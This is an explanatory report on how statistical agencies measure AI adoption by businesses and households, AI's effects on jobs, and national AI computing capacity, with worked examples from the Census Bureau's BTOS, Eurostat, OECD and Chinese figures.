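# Official statistics as indicators of frontier AI computing and AI's effects on jobs

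## What statistical agencies measure and what a forecaster needs

Official statistics are figures that a public agency produces using published methods, with legal guarantees of its independence and of confidentiality for the people and firms that supply the data. The unemployment rate and the inflation rate are the best-known examples. In the United States, the main producers are the Census Bureau, which surveys households and businesses; the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers employment, pay and prices; and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts. Many other countries have a single office, such as Statistics Canada.

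Some statistical agencies have asked businesses about artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. Forecasters and governments would also like them to measure how much computing goes into the most advanced AI models, how much people use these models, and what happens to jobs as a result. Whether existing statistical systems can provide this information depends on how agencies produce official figures.

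### From a register to a published figure

Statistical agencies base business statistics on a business register, a list of all active firms and their sites. They draw survey samples from the register and match other records to it. The US register combines information from the Census Bureau, the tax authority, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Social Security Administration, according to *Documenting the Business Register and Related Economic Business Data*. Payroll tax records keep its employment figures current and income tax records supply figures for receipts, while for companies with several sites the Census Bureau relies on yearly surveys. Household surveys start from a list of addresses.

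The agency next draws a sample. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which businesses answer online and which includes questions on AI, is a typical example. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the yearly sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, with the same percentage drawn from each combination of industry and state. The bureau splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks. Answering is voluntary, and *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's review for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, puts the response rate at about 10 to 15 percent.

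The agency then weights the answers. Suppose a town has 900 small firms and 100 large ones, and the agency samples 90 of the small and 50 of the large. Each sampled small firm stands for ten firms and each large one for two. If 9 of the small firms and 25 of the large ones use AI, the raw share in the sample is 34 out of 140, or 24 percent. The weighted share is (9 × 10 + 25 × 2) / 1,000, or 14 percent, which is the proper estimate for the town's firms. The agency could also publish an employment-weighted figure, counting each firm in proportion to its workforce. If every small firm has 5 employees and every large one has 200, this figure is 43 percent. It measures the share of workers whose employer uses AI, but not how many of them use it themselves.

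To account for firms that do not respond, the Census Bureau gives more weight to those that do, first within groups of similar size in the same state and then within groups of similar size in the same industry. This works if the respondents and non-respondents in each group are alike. If firms that are keen on AI are more likely to respond, the survey will overstate AI use, and weights based on state, industry and size will not correct this. The published margin of error does not include this bias because it covers only the random variation from sampling.

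Agencies also produce some figures without a questionnaire, by reusing administrative data. These are records that another public programme collects for its own purposes, such as employers' unemployment insurance filings.

Before publishing, the agency applies disclosure control, rules against releasing any figure that would let someone work out one respondent's data. US law allows the Census Bureau to use the data it collects only for statistical purposes, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*, means describing groups "without identifying the individuals or organizations" in them. A table cell that covers only one or two firms is therefore hard to publish, however important those firms are.

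Official statistics are usually revised after publication. Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks almost 120,000 businesses and public bodies how many people they have on the payroll, and once a year it corrects the result against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly the whole workforce. Berger (2026) noted in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that in late August 2026 the survey ran to July but the records only to December 2025. Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, lists downward revisions of 598,000 jobs for the year to March 2024 and 898,000 for the year to March 2025, and a preliminary one of 79,000 for the year to March 2026. If AI had eliminated half a million jobs in the year to March 2025, that loss would have been smaller than the later correction to the total.

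### A maximum, a volume and a difference

Frontier training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the largest AI models of the day. It is a maximum over a few firms. If five developers' largest training runs took 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 units of computing, the frontier is 10. A sample that misses the last developer gives 3, and weighting the other responses cannot correct the error, because none of them represents the missing developer. Neither the total of 18 nor the average of 3.6 is a substitute for the maximum. For example, if ten more companies trained small models, the total would rise but the frontier would not change. Statistical agencies have designed most of their methods to estimate totals and averages. To track a maximum, they would need a complete list of the few companies able to set it and a truthful answer from each, and disclosure control would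 then make it hard to publish the result.

The use of AI models is spread over millions of users, so sample surveys are well suited to measuring it. But agencies usually publish the AI use rate, the share of firms or workers that report using AI in a stated period, which does not show how much each one uses it. A shop that once had a chatbot write a poster and a bank that runs every loan application through a model each count as one user. The rate cannot exceed 100 percent, while the volume of use can keep multiplying after every firm reports using AI. Respondents also have to know that they use AI, and Goldschlag points out that it is often built into specialised software whose users are unaware of it.

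AI-attributable labour change is the difference between actual employment, hours or pay and what they would have been without AI. Agencies measure the first well, but nobody can observe the second. Suppose the number of translators in a country falls from 50,000 to 45,000. AI accounts for 2,000 lost jobs if the number would otherwise have fallen to 47,000, and 7,000 if it would have grown to 52,000, but the official figure is 45,000 either way. Goldschlag points out that jobs AI could affect are often also jobs people can do from home, so a change in home-working policy could produce the same pattern in the data. Asking employers directly helps while AI is new to them, but a firm that adopts AI and reorganises around it will find it harder each year to say whether AI or the reorganisation changed its staffing. More data can narrow the range of plausible estimates, but every estimate depends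 on an assumption about what would have happened without AI.

### Five tests for a statistical series

A statistical series' usefulness to a forecaster depends first on how closely it measures the quantity being forecast. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, records people's occupations and whether they have work, but has no questions on AI. Researchers fill the gap with AI exposure scores, which rate how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks. The combined data track employment in jobs that AI might affect, but do not directly measure the effect of AI.

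The Business Trends and Outlook Survey excludes farms, government, private households that employ staff, and all businesses without employees. It therefore does not cover a freelance illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator.

Survey results are comparable over time only if the method stays the same. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, and the share of firms answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Statisticians call such a change a series break. The series also has a gap, because the bureau collected no data for the weeks from 6 October to 16 November, during a government shutdown, and did not collect it later.

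Surveys differ widely in how quickly their results are published. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey appears every two weeks. The Annual Business Survey, a longer and more detailed Census Bureau questionnaire, asked in 2023 about AI use from 2020 to 2022, and its results came out in autumn 2024. Almost all of the period it asked about came before the release of ChatGPT.

Lastly, a forecast needs a definition precise enough to settle it. "Will a quarter of firms use AI by 2028?" can't be answered until someone names a resolution source (the published figure that decides whether the forecast came true) and specifies the wording of the survey question, the period, the weighting, and whether the first or the revised number counts. In the invented town above, the answer is no if every firm counts equally (14 percent) and yes if firms are weighted by employment (43 percent).

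These demands conflict. A frequent survey has to be short, and its estimates for small groups are noisy. If an agency fixes its definition of AI to keep results comparable, the definition gradually stops matching what people mean by AI, but updating it breaks the series.

### What happened with computers and e-commerce

The agencies faced much the same problem when computers and then online trade spread through the economy in the 1990s. *Government Statistics*, a 2000 paper on the federal programmes of the time, compared the possible effect of electronic business with that of the computer's arrival a generation earlier. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a Census Bureau talk, Jarmin (2026) says of that period that "we weren't ready then" and that the effect of information technology on productivity became visible in hindsight.

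Mesenbourg's *Measuring the Digital Economy* describes in detail how the Census Bureau prepared to measure e-commerce, beginning in early 1999, when Mesenbourg was its assistant director for economic programmes. Staff spent almost six months on definitions because officials, companies and the press were using the same words for different things. They distinguished e-business infrastructure (computers, networks, programmers) from e-business processes (anything a firm does over a network, from ordering parts to training staff) and from e-commerce (the value of goods and services sold online).

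That autumn the bureau added two questions to its monthly survey of some 8,000 retailers, asking whether they sold online and, if so, for how many dollars. The first estimate appeared on 2 March 2000. *Digital Economy 2000* (2000), a Commerce Department report, gives it as $5.3 billion for the last quarter of 1999, or 0.64 percent of retail sales. Mesenbourg's table a year later lists $5.198 billion and 0.63 percent for the same quarter. A revision this small can change whether a forecast is counted as correct. Mesenbourg's preliminary figure for the last quarter of 2000 is 1.01 percent, so a forecast that online sales would pass 1 percent of retail sales would have been correct on first publication, but a later cut of 1.5 percent in the online total would have made it wrong.

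Retail got most of the attention in e-commerce but was a small part of it. When the bureau put similar questions to other industries, it found that manufacturers had shipped $485 billion of goods ordered online in 1999, against $15 billion for retailers. Plants that took orders over electronic data interchange, an older kind of private network between companies, accounted for 59 percent of the manufacturing total, and plants that relied mostly on the Internet accounted for 5 percent. AI statistics that concentrate on chatbots could similarly miss much of the volume if it comes from software calling a model with no person typing.

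Plant managers did not know the word "extranet", and some manufacturers who filed their forms over the Internet stated that their plant had no network connection. Accountants, who fill in most business surveys, could report online sales but were the wrong people to ask about how the factory used its network.

The administration asked Congress for $8.5 million for the programme and got $2.0 million. The bureau kept the sales questions but had no funds to repeat its questions on business processes, which Mesenbourg thought "likely to be far more important" than the sales figures. It also put its plans for measuring infrastructure on hold. It could not afford to extend the yearly wholesale survey to agents, brokers and electronic marketplaces, although wholesalers of the type it left out made 44 percent of all wholesale sales in 1997.

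An agency can produce its first official figure on a new topic in about a year if it adds questions to an existing survey, but this works fastest for topics close to what it already surveys. Training compute is part of infrastructure, which the bureau never got to measuring. Jarmin argues that the agencies are in much better shape than in 1999, citing databases that follow firms over time and link workers to their employers, online data collection, and AI questions already being asked in surveys. These help measure AI use and jobs, but none of them measures the amount of computing.

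### The case for public monitoring of AI

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made the fullest early argument for extending this kind of measurement to AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They observe that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learn about AI by convening experts, which is slow and haphazard. Yet AI research constantly produces data, such as test scores, papers and records of the computing used to achieve a result. They propose that governments build their own capacity to collect such data, and do so often enough to detect changes. They suggest tracking, among other things, AI adoption and spending by sector, the use of AI for particular economic tasks, and the share of talent, data and computing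 that different actors control. They treat computing as an early warning because the amount used to develop a language model correlates with its potential for both benefit and harm.

The comparison with inflation fits AI use well but training compute poorly. Price collectors can visit any shop, and no single shop moves the index, but a training run takes place inside one company. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to have privileged access to company information, and suggested estimating computing from published research papers, which works only while developers publish enough detail. *The Closing Window* (2026), a more recent argument for monitoring, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles.

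Whittlestone and Clark want governments to learn "which actors are likely to be developing and deploying highly capable systems", but the law forbids the Census Bureau to use its survey data to identify actors. An early-warning system of that sort would need a regulator or some other body with different powers, even if it used statistical methods.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, others would fill the gap, most likely with company-funded measurement that suited commercial interests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) took up the call for governments to monitor AI as they monitor other sectors. Others did step in, though some were more disinterested than Whittlestone and Clark feared. Goldschlag describes academics and polling firms running their own surveys of AI use, with small samples and questions that are tested less than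 those in federal surveys.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to study AI's effect on the labour market "by using data they already collect" (quoted in Pierson, 2025, *Just-released White House AI Action Plan has they two items involving BLS*). The plan also sets up a research hub at the Department of Labor to produce recurring analyses, which will combine public and private data, according to the department's *AI Workforce Hub* page. Both items concern adoption, jobs and wages, and neither includes a request for figures on the computing behind the models.

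## Business surveys of AI use

AI use by businesses is the only one of the three quantities for which statistical agencies already publish a regular series. The most frequent series is the US Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). In its latest figures, 25.0 percent of US businesses with employees had used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of every national figure since November 2025 by the consultancy Kent Applied. Other US estimates, which come from different questions put to different people, are two or three times as high. A forecaster who mixes the estimates, or overlooks a change in the questions behind one of them, can badly misjudge the speed of adoption.

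### From a sampled firm to a rate

The Census Bureau keeps a sampled firm in the BTOS for a year and contacts it every twelve weeks, so the firm receives the questionnaire four or five times. The questionnaire has 24 questions about the previous two weeks and the coming six months, and the firm has two weeks to answer. The Bureau publishes results quickly because it leaves late replies out of its tables and does not edit the rest. For example, on 22 October 2026 it published the AI use rate for the two weeks ending 4 October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

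The survey's weakness is its low response rate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B* (2024) gives an expected response rate of at least 30 percent, but Goldschlag reports 10 to 15 percent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, counts about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error around a rate of 25 percent is about half a percentage point either way. Nonresponse could cause a much larger error. If 25 percent of respondents used AI but only 20 percent of the other 180,000 firms in the panel did, the true rate would be 20.5 percent.

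Large firms are scarce in the sample because most businesses are small and the bureau does not oversample large ones. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but account for 56.2 percent of employment. By Allen's count, they supply 2.2 percent of BTOS responses, or roughly 440 firms per survey. A company with sites in several states or sectors counts once in the national total but is left out of the state or sector breakdown, so the biggest companies are often missing from the detailed tables. Goldschlag found that about 28 percent of state-level figures were also missing because of disclosure control.

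The bureau keeps respondents who answer "do not know" in the denominator. About 10 to 11 percent chose that answer in late 2025, so the 18 percent who said yes were 20 percent of those who gave a definite answer.

The sample is divided into six panels that are surveyed in turn, so the reported rate can change simply because a different panel is answering. The rate dropped from 18.9 percent in late January 2026 to 17.5 percent two weeks later, but the two figures come from different panels. In the second panel, the rate rose slowly, from 17.3 percent twelve weeks earlier to 19.5 percent twelve weeks later. An average of six consecutive surveys covers the whole sample and is safer, but it can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of AI use by firm size, which Willison reproduced. It showed the rate among the largest firms falling from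 about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. The bureau had replaced its entire sample on 14 July, which may explain part of the fall. The bureau soon changed the question, so later figures can't be compared with those in the chart. Under the new wording, the rate for the same group of firms rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

### The change of question in November 2025

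From September 2023 the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. Its examples were "machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition, etc." That autumn, 3.8 percent of all firms and 13.8 percent of those in the information sector said they had, according to the bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). By September 2025 the overall rate had reached 10 percent.

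The U.S. Census Bureau deliberately chose a narrow wording to count AI use that mattered to a firm's output and exclude "simple tasks like drafting emails" (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

Interviews with respondents revealed two problems with the phrase "producing goods or services" in the Census Bureau's question about AI use. Some firms did not see themselves as producers of goods or services and thought the question did not apply to them. Others first answered no, then mentioned AI that they used for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or that came as part of their software. From 17 November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "any of its business functions" and left the rest of the question unchanged. The bureau reported the interview findings in its notice of the change, which is quoted in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business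 AI adoption* by Ramp, a US company that provides payment cards and spending software to businesses.

The first survey with the new wording gave a rate of 17.3 percent. Some of the increase must be real growth, because the last survey with the old wording was about two months earlier. That growth must be small, since the old rate had risen by only 3.9 points in the year to September, or about two-thirds of a point every two months. The rest of the increase came from the new wording, which affected some industries more than others. Among the five large industries that Allen compared, the rate rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing, presumably because manufacturers use AI more often in the office than on the production line.

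Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, spoke to a Census economist who worked on the survey and had argued against the change because it meant starting again and losing the ability to track adoption from 2023 to 2025. Kharazian had been saying for nearly a year that the official figures were too low, and supports the new wording because a large share of American work happens in the back office. The new question seems better for measuring how many firms use AI at all, but the bureau could have avoided some of the loss of comparability. An agency can put the old question to a random half of its sample and the new one to the other half for a few months, then publish the ratio between the two results. The published BTOS series switches from one wording to the other without any overlap.

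A forecaster who downloads the series in December 2025 and overlooks the new question would see the rate rise from 10 to 17.3 percent in two months, or 3.65 points a month. At that pace, it would pass 50 percent in mid-August 2026. With steady percentage growth instead (73 percent every two months), it would pass 50 percent in March. The actual rate was about 19 percent in March and about 23 percent in August. The new wording also distorts changes over a full year. It accounts for about half of the 14-point rise in the published rate between September 2025 (10 percent) and September 2026 (23.8 percent).

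Multiplying all the old figures by 1.73 to create one long series assumes that office and production uses of AI grew at the same rate from 2023 to 2025, which cannot be checked with answers to the old question. A single factor would also be far off for particular industries, since the ratio was 1.47 in professional services and 2.59 in manufacturing.

The new wording lasted eleven months. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Since 19 October the bureau has asked firms whether they "use Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the November 2025 examples, which were technologies, with uses such as "SI-powered forecasting or pricing". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical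 intellect beyond human abilities, so a respondent who skips the words in brackets could reasonably answer no.

So far the effect looks small. The rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the two surveys since. It had been rising by about half a point per survey since early August, so the two new figures are a little under a point below the earlier trend. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9 percent, and that nobody has established a link with the new name. If about four more respondents in a hundred chose "do not know", and they would otherwise have answered like everyone else, the share saying yes would fall by about one point. A fall of that size fits the figures, but differences between panels can be just as large,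 and two surveys are too few to tell the explanations apart.

### Counting firms or counting jobs

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the bureau put extra questions on AI to the whole BTOS sample, one panel after another. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from this supplement that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher because large firms were more likely to use AI. The rate was 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

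A reader can make a rough version of the same adjustment for later months. Willison's averages for October 2026 are 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5 percent for those with 100 to 249, 27.9 percent for those with 50 to 99, and about 23 percent below that. Allen lists the share of employment in each group. Multiplying and adding gives

0.562 × 40.7 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.266 × 23 ≈ 34 percent,

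compared with about 23 percent of firms. The result is probably too low, because it treats a firm with 300 employees and one with 300,000 as equally likely to use AI.

The two rates can also change at different speeds. From December 2025 to May 2026, the bureau found that AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Those smaller firms make up most businesses but have a much smaller share of the jobs. A forecast of "the share of businesses using AI" is therefore mostly about shops, cafés and small offices, and AI could reach many more workers without raising that share much.

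### Why estimates for 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent

By late summer 2025, estimates of the share of businesses using AI from the old BTOS question were between 9 and 10 percent. Within a few months, other sources had published figures several times higher.

The Census Bureau's own alternative, the Annual Business Survey, goes to between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses depending on the year, but only occasionally includes AI questions. The bureau asked about related technologies such as machine vision in the 2018 and 2021 surveys, and about AI itself in 2019 and 2023. The 2023 survey found that about 6 percent of firms had used AI in 2020 to 2022. In late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the BTOS found 3.8 percent. AI use is unlikely to have fallen in between, and the two surveys used different questions and covered different lengths of time, three years in the first and two weeks in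 the BTOS.

Ramp measures AI use from its customers' payments, counting a firm as a user if it paid for any AI product during the month. By this measure, 46.6 percent of its customers used AI in December 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 55.9 percent by September 2026. Payment data avoid misunderstood questions and "do not know" answers, but they leave out free use, and Ramp thinks it undercounts firms that use Google's Gemini at no charge through their office software. A more serious limitation is that Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US firms. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, but these data cannot support that claim. Between December and September, Ramp's rate grew by a fifth, while the BTOS rate grew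 by a third.

The highest figures come from executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that 69 percent of firms use AI. Its US figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which received 1,032 responses to its AI questions in November 2025 and gave an employment-weighted rate of 78 percent. The rate reported by workers is in between. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which is run by academics and has 5,000 to 6,000 responses, 41 percent said that they used generative AI for their job.

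| Measure | What counts as use | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey | Any AI use by the firm | 2020–2022 | about 6% of firms |
| BTOS, old question | Use in producing goods or services in the last two weeks | September 2025 | 10% of firms |
| BTOS, new question | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | November 2025 | 17% of firms |
| BTOS supplement, employment-weighted | Use in a business function | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% |
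| Real-Time Population Survey | Worker uses generative AI for the job | November 2025 | 41% of workers |
| Ramp payment data | Any payment for AI in the month | December 2025 | 47% of firms in Ramp's data |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, employment-weighted | Large language models only | November 2025 | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, employment-weighted | Any of seven AI technologies | November 2025 | 78% |

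Allen thinks the biggest reason for the spread is probably who is in each sample and whether the figure counts firms or people. Data from the BTOS supplement show that this explains less of the spread than one might expect. Weighting by employment, as the executive survey does, raises the BTOS figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points between it and the executive survey's 78 percent. The executive survey's larger share of big firms can't account for the rest, because only about 30 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in the BTOS that winter.

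The definition of AI matters more. The executives saw a list of seven technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory with robots and no chatbots could count as an AI user. Counting only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lowers the rate from 78 to 54 percent. That is still 22 percentage points above the employment-weighted BTOS figure, which covers every kind of AI.

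Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the people answering. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know best what their firm uses. Allen adds that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI, and that firms in the BTOS may have come to assume that the bureau means substantial use. A list also helps people remember what they use. Someone who reads "text generation using large language models" may think of a chatbot subscription that a general question about AI would not have brought to mind.

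### Eurostat's list of technologies

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms with at least 10 employees. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that the share of these firms using AI rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025. The 2025 share was 42 percent in Denmark and 16.4 percent in Italy.

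Compared with the old BTOS rate, these figures made European firms appear well ahead of American ones, although surveys of workers found the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of the discrepancy to question wording. Eurostat also asks what firms use AI for, and only about 21 percent of those that use it do so in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. In early 2025, about 7 percent of US firms used AI in production, compared with 4 percent in the EU. Applying the European relationship to the US figure gave a predicted US rate of 34 percent for any purpose.

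The November 2025 change of question tested this prediction, and the result was 17 percent. The prediction was right about the direction but wrong about the size by half, or by more if the starting point is the 10 percent of autumn 2025, from which the same method predicts 45 percent. The St. Louis Fed economists show that Eurostat's exclusion of very small firms makes little difference. They suspect that Eurostat's list of eight technologies matters more, because it probably prompts more firms to say yes than one general question does. The BTOS supplement offers some support, since 23 percent of firms reported workers using AI in their tasks and only 18 percent reported using it in a business function. The European relationship between the two measures also may not hold in the United States. Putting Eurostat's list to a random part of the BTOS sample would show which explanation is right.

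### Asking households

Household surveys reach people business surveys miss, including the self-employed and employees who use AI without telling their employer. In the EU, 32.7 percent of people said they had used generative AI tools in the previous three months.

There is no standard survey question about AI use yet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, brought together a group of statisticians in 2025 to work towards one. An annex to the ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) shows how much countries' questions differ. Austria asked people whether they had ever used AI tools to generate content, while Brazil and Slovenia asked about the last three months, Colombia about the last twelve and Britain about the past month. South Korea asked which AI services people "know or have experience in", which groups people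 who have only heard of a service with those who have used it. The published rates would differ even if people in all these countries used AI in the same way, because someone who tried a chatbot once, several months ago, would count as a user in Austria but not in Britain.

The group advised against simply asking "Have you used AI?", because people are unsure what qualifies. It preferred concrete questions but could not decide between two forms. Questions about activities, such as generating an image or translating a text, are easier to answer. However, the list of activities has to change with the technology, and each change risks another break in the series. Questions about areas of life, such as work or education, keep the series stable, but people may not connect these areas with particular tools unless they see examples. The group wants countries to test both forms in interviews before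 it recommends one. Its five priorities for new indicators include whether and how often people use AI.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Most obviously, a use rate does not measure how often people use AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, but only 12 percent used it every day. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the BTOS supplement. When the use rate is 18 percent, the share of work done with AI can therefore be much smaller. There could also be a few very heavy users, which the rate would not reveal. Allen notes that the volume of text AI models process in a handful of areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to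 justify the investment in them, and none of these surveys would detect it.

The questions also do not measure how independently the AI works. A firm answers yes whether a clerk asks a chatbot to summarise a letter or an AI agent (a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself) handles refunds with nobody checking. The BTOS mentions "virtual agents", but only as an example of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that some firms use AI in a business function without any worker using it in their tasks. Some of these firms may have AI that runs unattended, but the published figures do not show how many. To measure autonomy, an agency would have to ask a more operational question, such as what share of customer enquiries the firm closes without staff reading them.

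The ITU group concluded that direct questions do not work well for measuring use of AI built into other software, and recommended that surveys cover only "conscious use". Respondents can answer questions about conscious use, but the remaining bias may change over time. If a supplier adds a visible AI button to its accounting program, reported use can rise even though no customer has decided to adopt AI. If users later stop noticing the AI in that program, reported use can fall while actual use grows.

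The share of firms using AI becomes a poor measure of growth in AI use well before it reaches 100 percent. Suppose the share rises from 80 percent to 90, 95 and then 97 percent over three years, while the amount each of these firms uses doubles every year. The share rises by about a fifth, but total use grows almost tenfold. The executives' figures already put US firms near 80 percent, while the BTOS figures put them far below it. The old BTOS question about producing goods and services would have stayed informative even longer than the new one, which is a reason to ask both.

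Questions with more than two possible answers would help with both frequency and the ceiling. The British government's survey of firms, reported in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the firm spends on it. If the share of a firm's staff using AI rises from a tenth to nine-tenths, such a survey records the change, whereas in the BTOS the firm answers yes both times.

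## National measures of AI chips, data centres and spending

Most firms that use AI run it on another company's computers, often in another country, so surveys of users cannot show how much computing capacity exists. Computing capacity is the number of calculations per second that installed AI chips could perform, whatever they are used for. To measure it, public bodies have to look at the chips themselves, the buildings that house them, the electricity they use or the money spent on them. China publishes a national total for computing capacity. Most other official figures cover electricity or spending, from which analysts must estimate the number of chips.

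### Counting the places that rent out AI chips

In October 2025 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, published a method for comparing countries using only public information. Its earlier paper, *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence*, had listed the available proxies and the obstacles to measuring national capacity. The new method, described in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counts cloud regions, the geographic areas in which a cloud provider offers computers for rent. Researchers list the regions of nine large providers, which together receive over 70 percent of the world's spending on public cloud services. They check each provider's website and customer pages for the AI chips that customers can rent in each region, then add up the regions by country and by what the chips can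 do.

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports a smaller pilot in 2023, which found 187 cloud regions run by six providers in 39 economies. Of these regions, 101 were in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members had public cloud regions with chips capable of training advanced models, and four more had regions with chips suited only to running them. The other 21 members had no public cloud regions with AI chips.

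The method is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it. Unlike business surveys, it does not depend on companies answering or use confidential data. Its main limit is that it records whether a region rents out training chips but not how many, so a region with eight counts the same as one with 100,000.

The OECD has since automated the count with a program that queries the providers' public interfaces and records the chips on offer in each availability zone, which is one or more data centres within a region. The OECD sorts chips into four tiers, from those that can train models to those of no use for AI, and gives each zone the tier of its best chip. The top tier is broad enough to include both Nvidia's A40, a graphics card from 2020, and Nvidia's B300, which performs more than ten times as many operations per second. The published list also places one Google chip, the TPU v3, in both of the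 top two tiers, so it is unclear how to classify a zone where that is the best chip.

One OECD indicator, the share of a country's zones in each tier, can move in the wrong direction. If two of a country's ten zones have top-tier chips, the top-tier share is 20 percent. If a provider then opens ten zones for ordinary computing, that share falls to 10 percent, although the country has lost no AI chips. The change from regions to zones also breaks the series with the 2023 pilot.

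The method also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers, which is a bigger gap for anyone interested in frontier models. A data centre that a developer builds for its own training runs is not counted. The automated version covers seven providers so far, and Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent large clusters to AI developers, are still to be added. Forecasters could use the data to settle whether a given country has training chips for rent by 2028, but not how many it has.

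### China's national total

China's National Data Administration publishes a figure for quantity. Its yearly report on digital development put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to the CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article republished by a Chinese trade promotion body. One PFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the total is

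1.59 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> = 1.59 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second.

Such a number is often expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would have the same capacity. The conversion requires an assumption about numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 0.99 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, the usual basis for quoting training performance, and about 1.98 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. China's figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it is in 16-bit operations, and about 0.8 million if it is in 8-bit operations. Manufacturers also advertise rates twice these for calculations that skip zeros. If the total adds up 8-bit rates of that kind, it equals only 0.4 million H100s.

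The CCPIT article doesn't specify the numerical precision or which machines count as "intelligent". In Chinese usage, the word normally distinguishes AI chips from ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. The article defines computing power in general as the combined capacity to process information, send it over networks and store it. Only processing capacity can be expressed in PFLOPS, so the published number must rest on a narrower definition.

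The article also reports that China had more than 13.73 million standard racks of computing equipment, so the total averages about 0.12 PFLOPS per rack, or an eighth of one H100. A single rack can hold dozens of AI chips, so the great majority of racks must contain none, and the number of racks or buildings is a poor measure of AI capacity. A national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can send work to 110,000 PFLOPS of their capacity, which is 7 percent of the national total if all of it is AI capacity. For the rest, it matters a great deal whether the administration added up operators' reports, equipment purchases or the planned size of projects, and the article does not explain which.

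The figure measures installed capacity, so it includes chips used to train models, chips used to serve users and idle chips. This capacity is spread across many sites, including 42 large clusters, and no developer could use all of it for one model. The article ranks China second in the world, but the United States has no official total for comparison.

A forecaster could use the Chinese series to settle a question such as whether capacity will pass 3 million PFLOPS by the end of 2027. The question would have to specify the numerical precision, because switching from 16-bit to 8-bit counting would nearly double the figure even if no chips were added.

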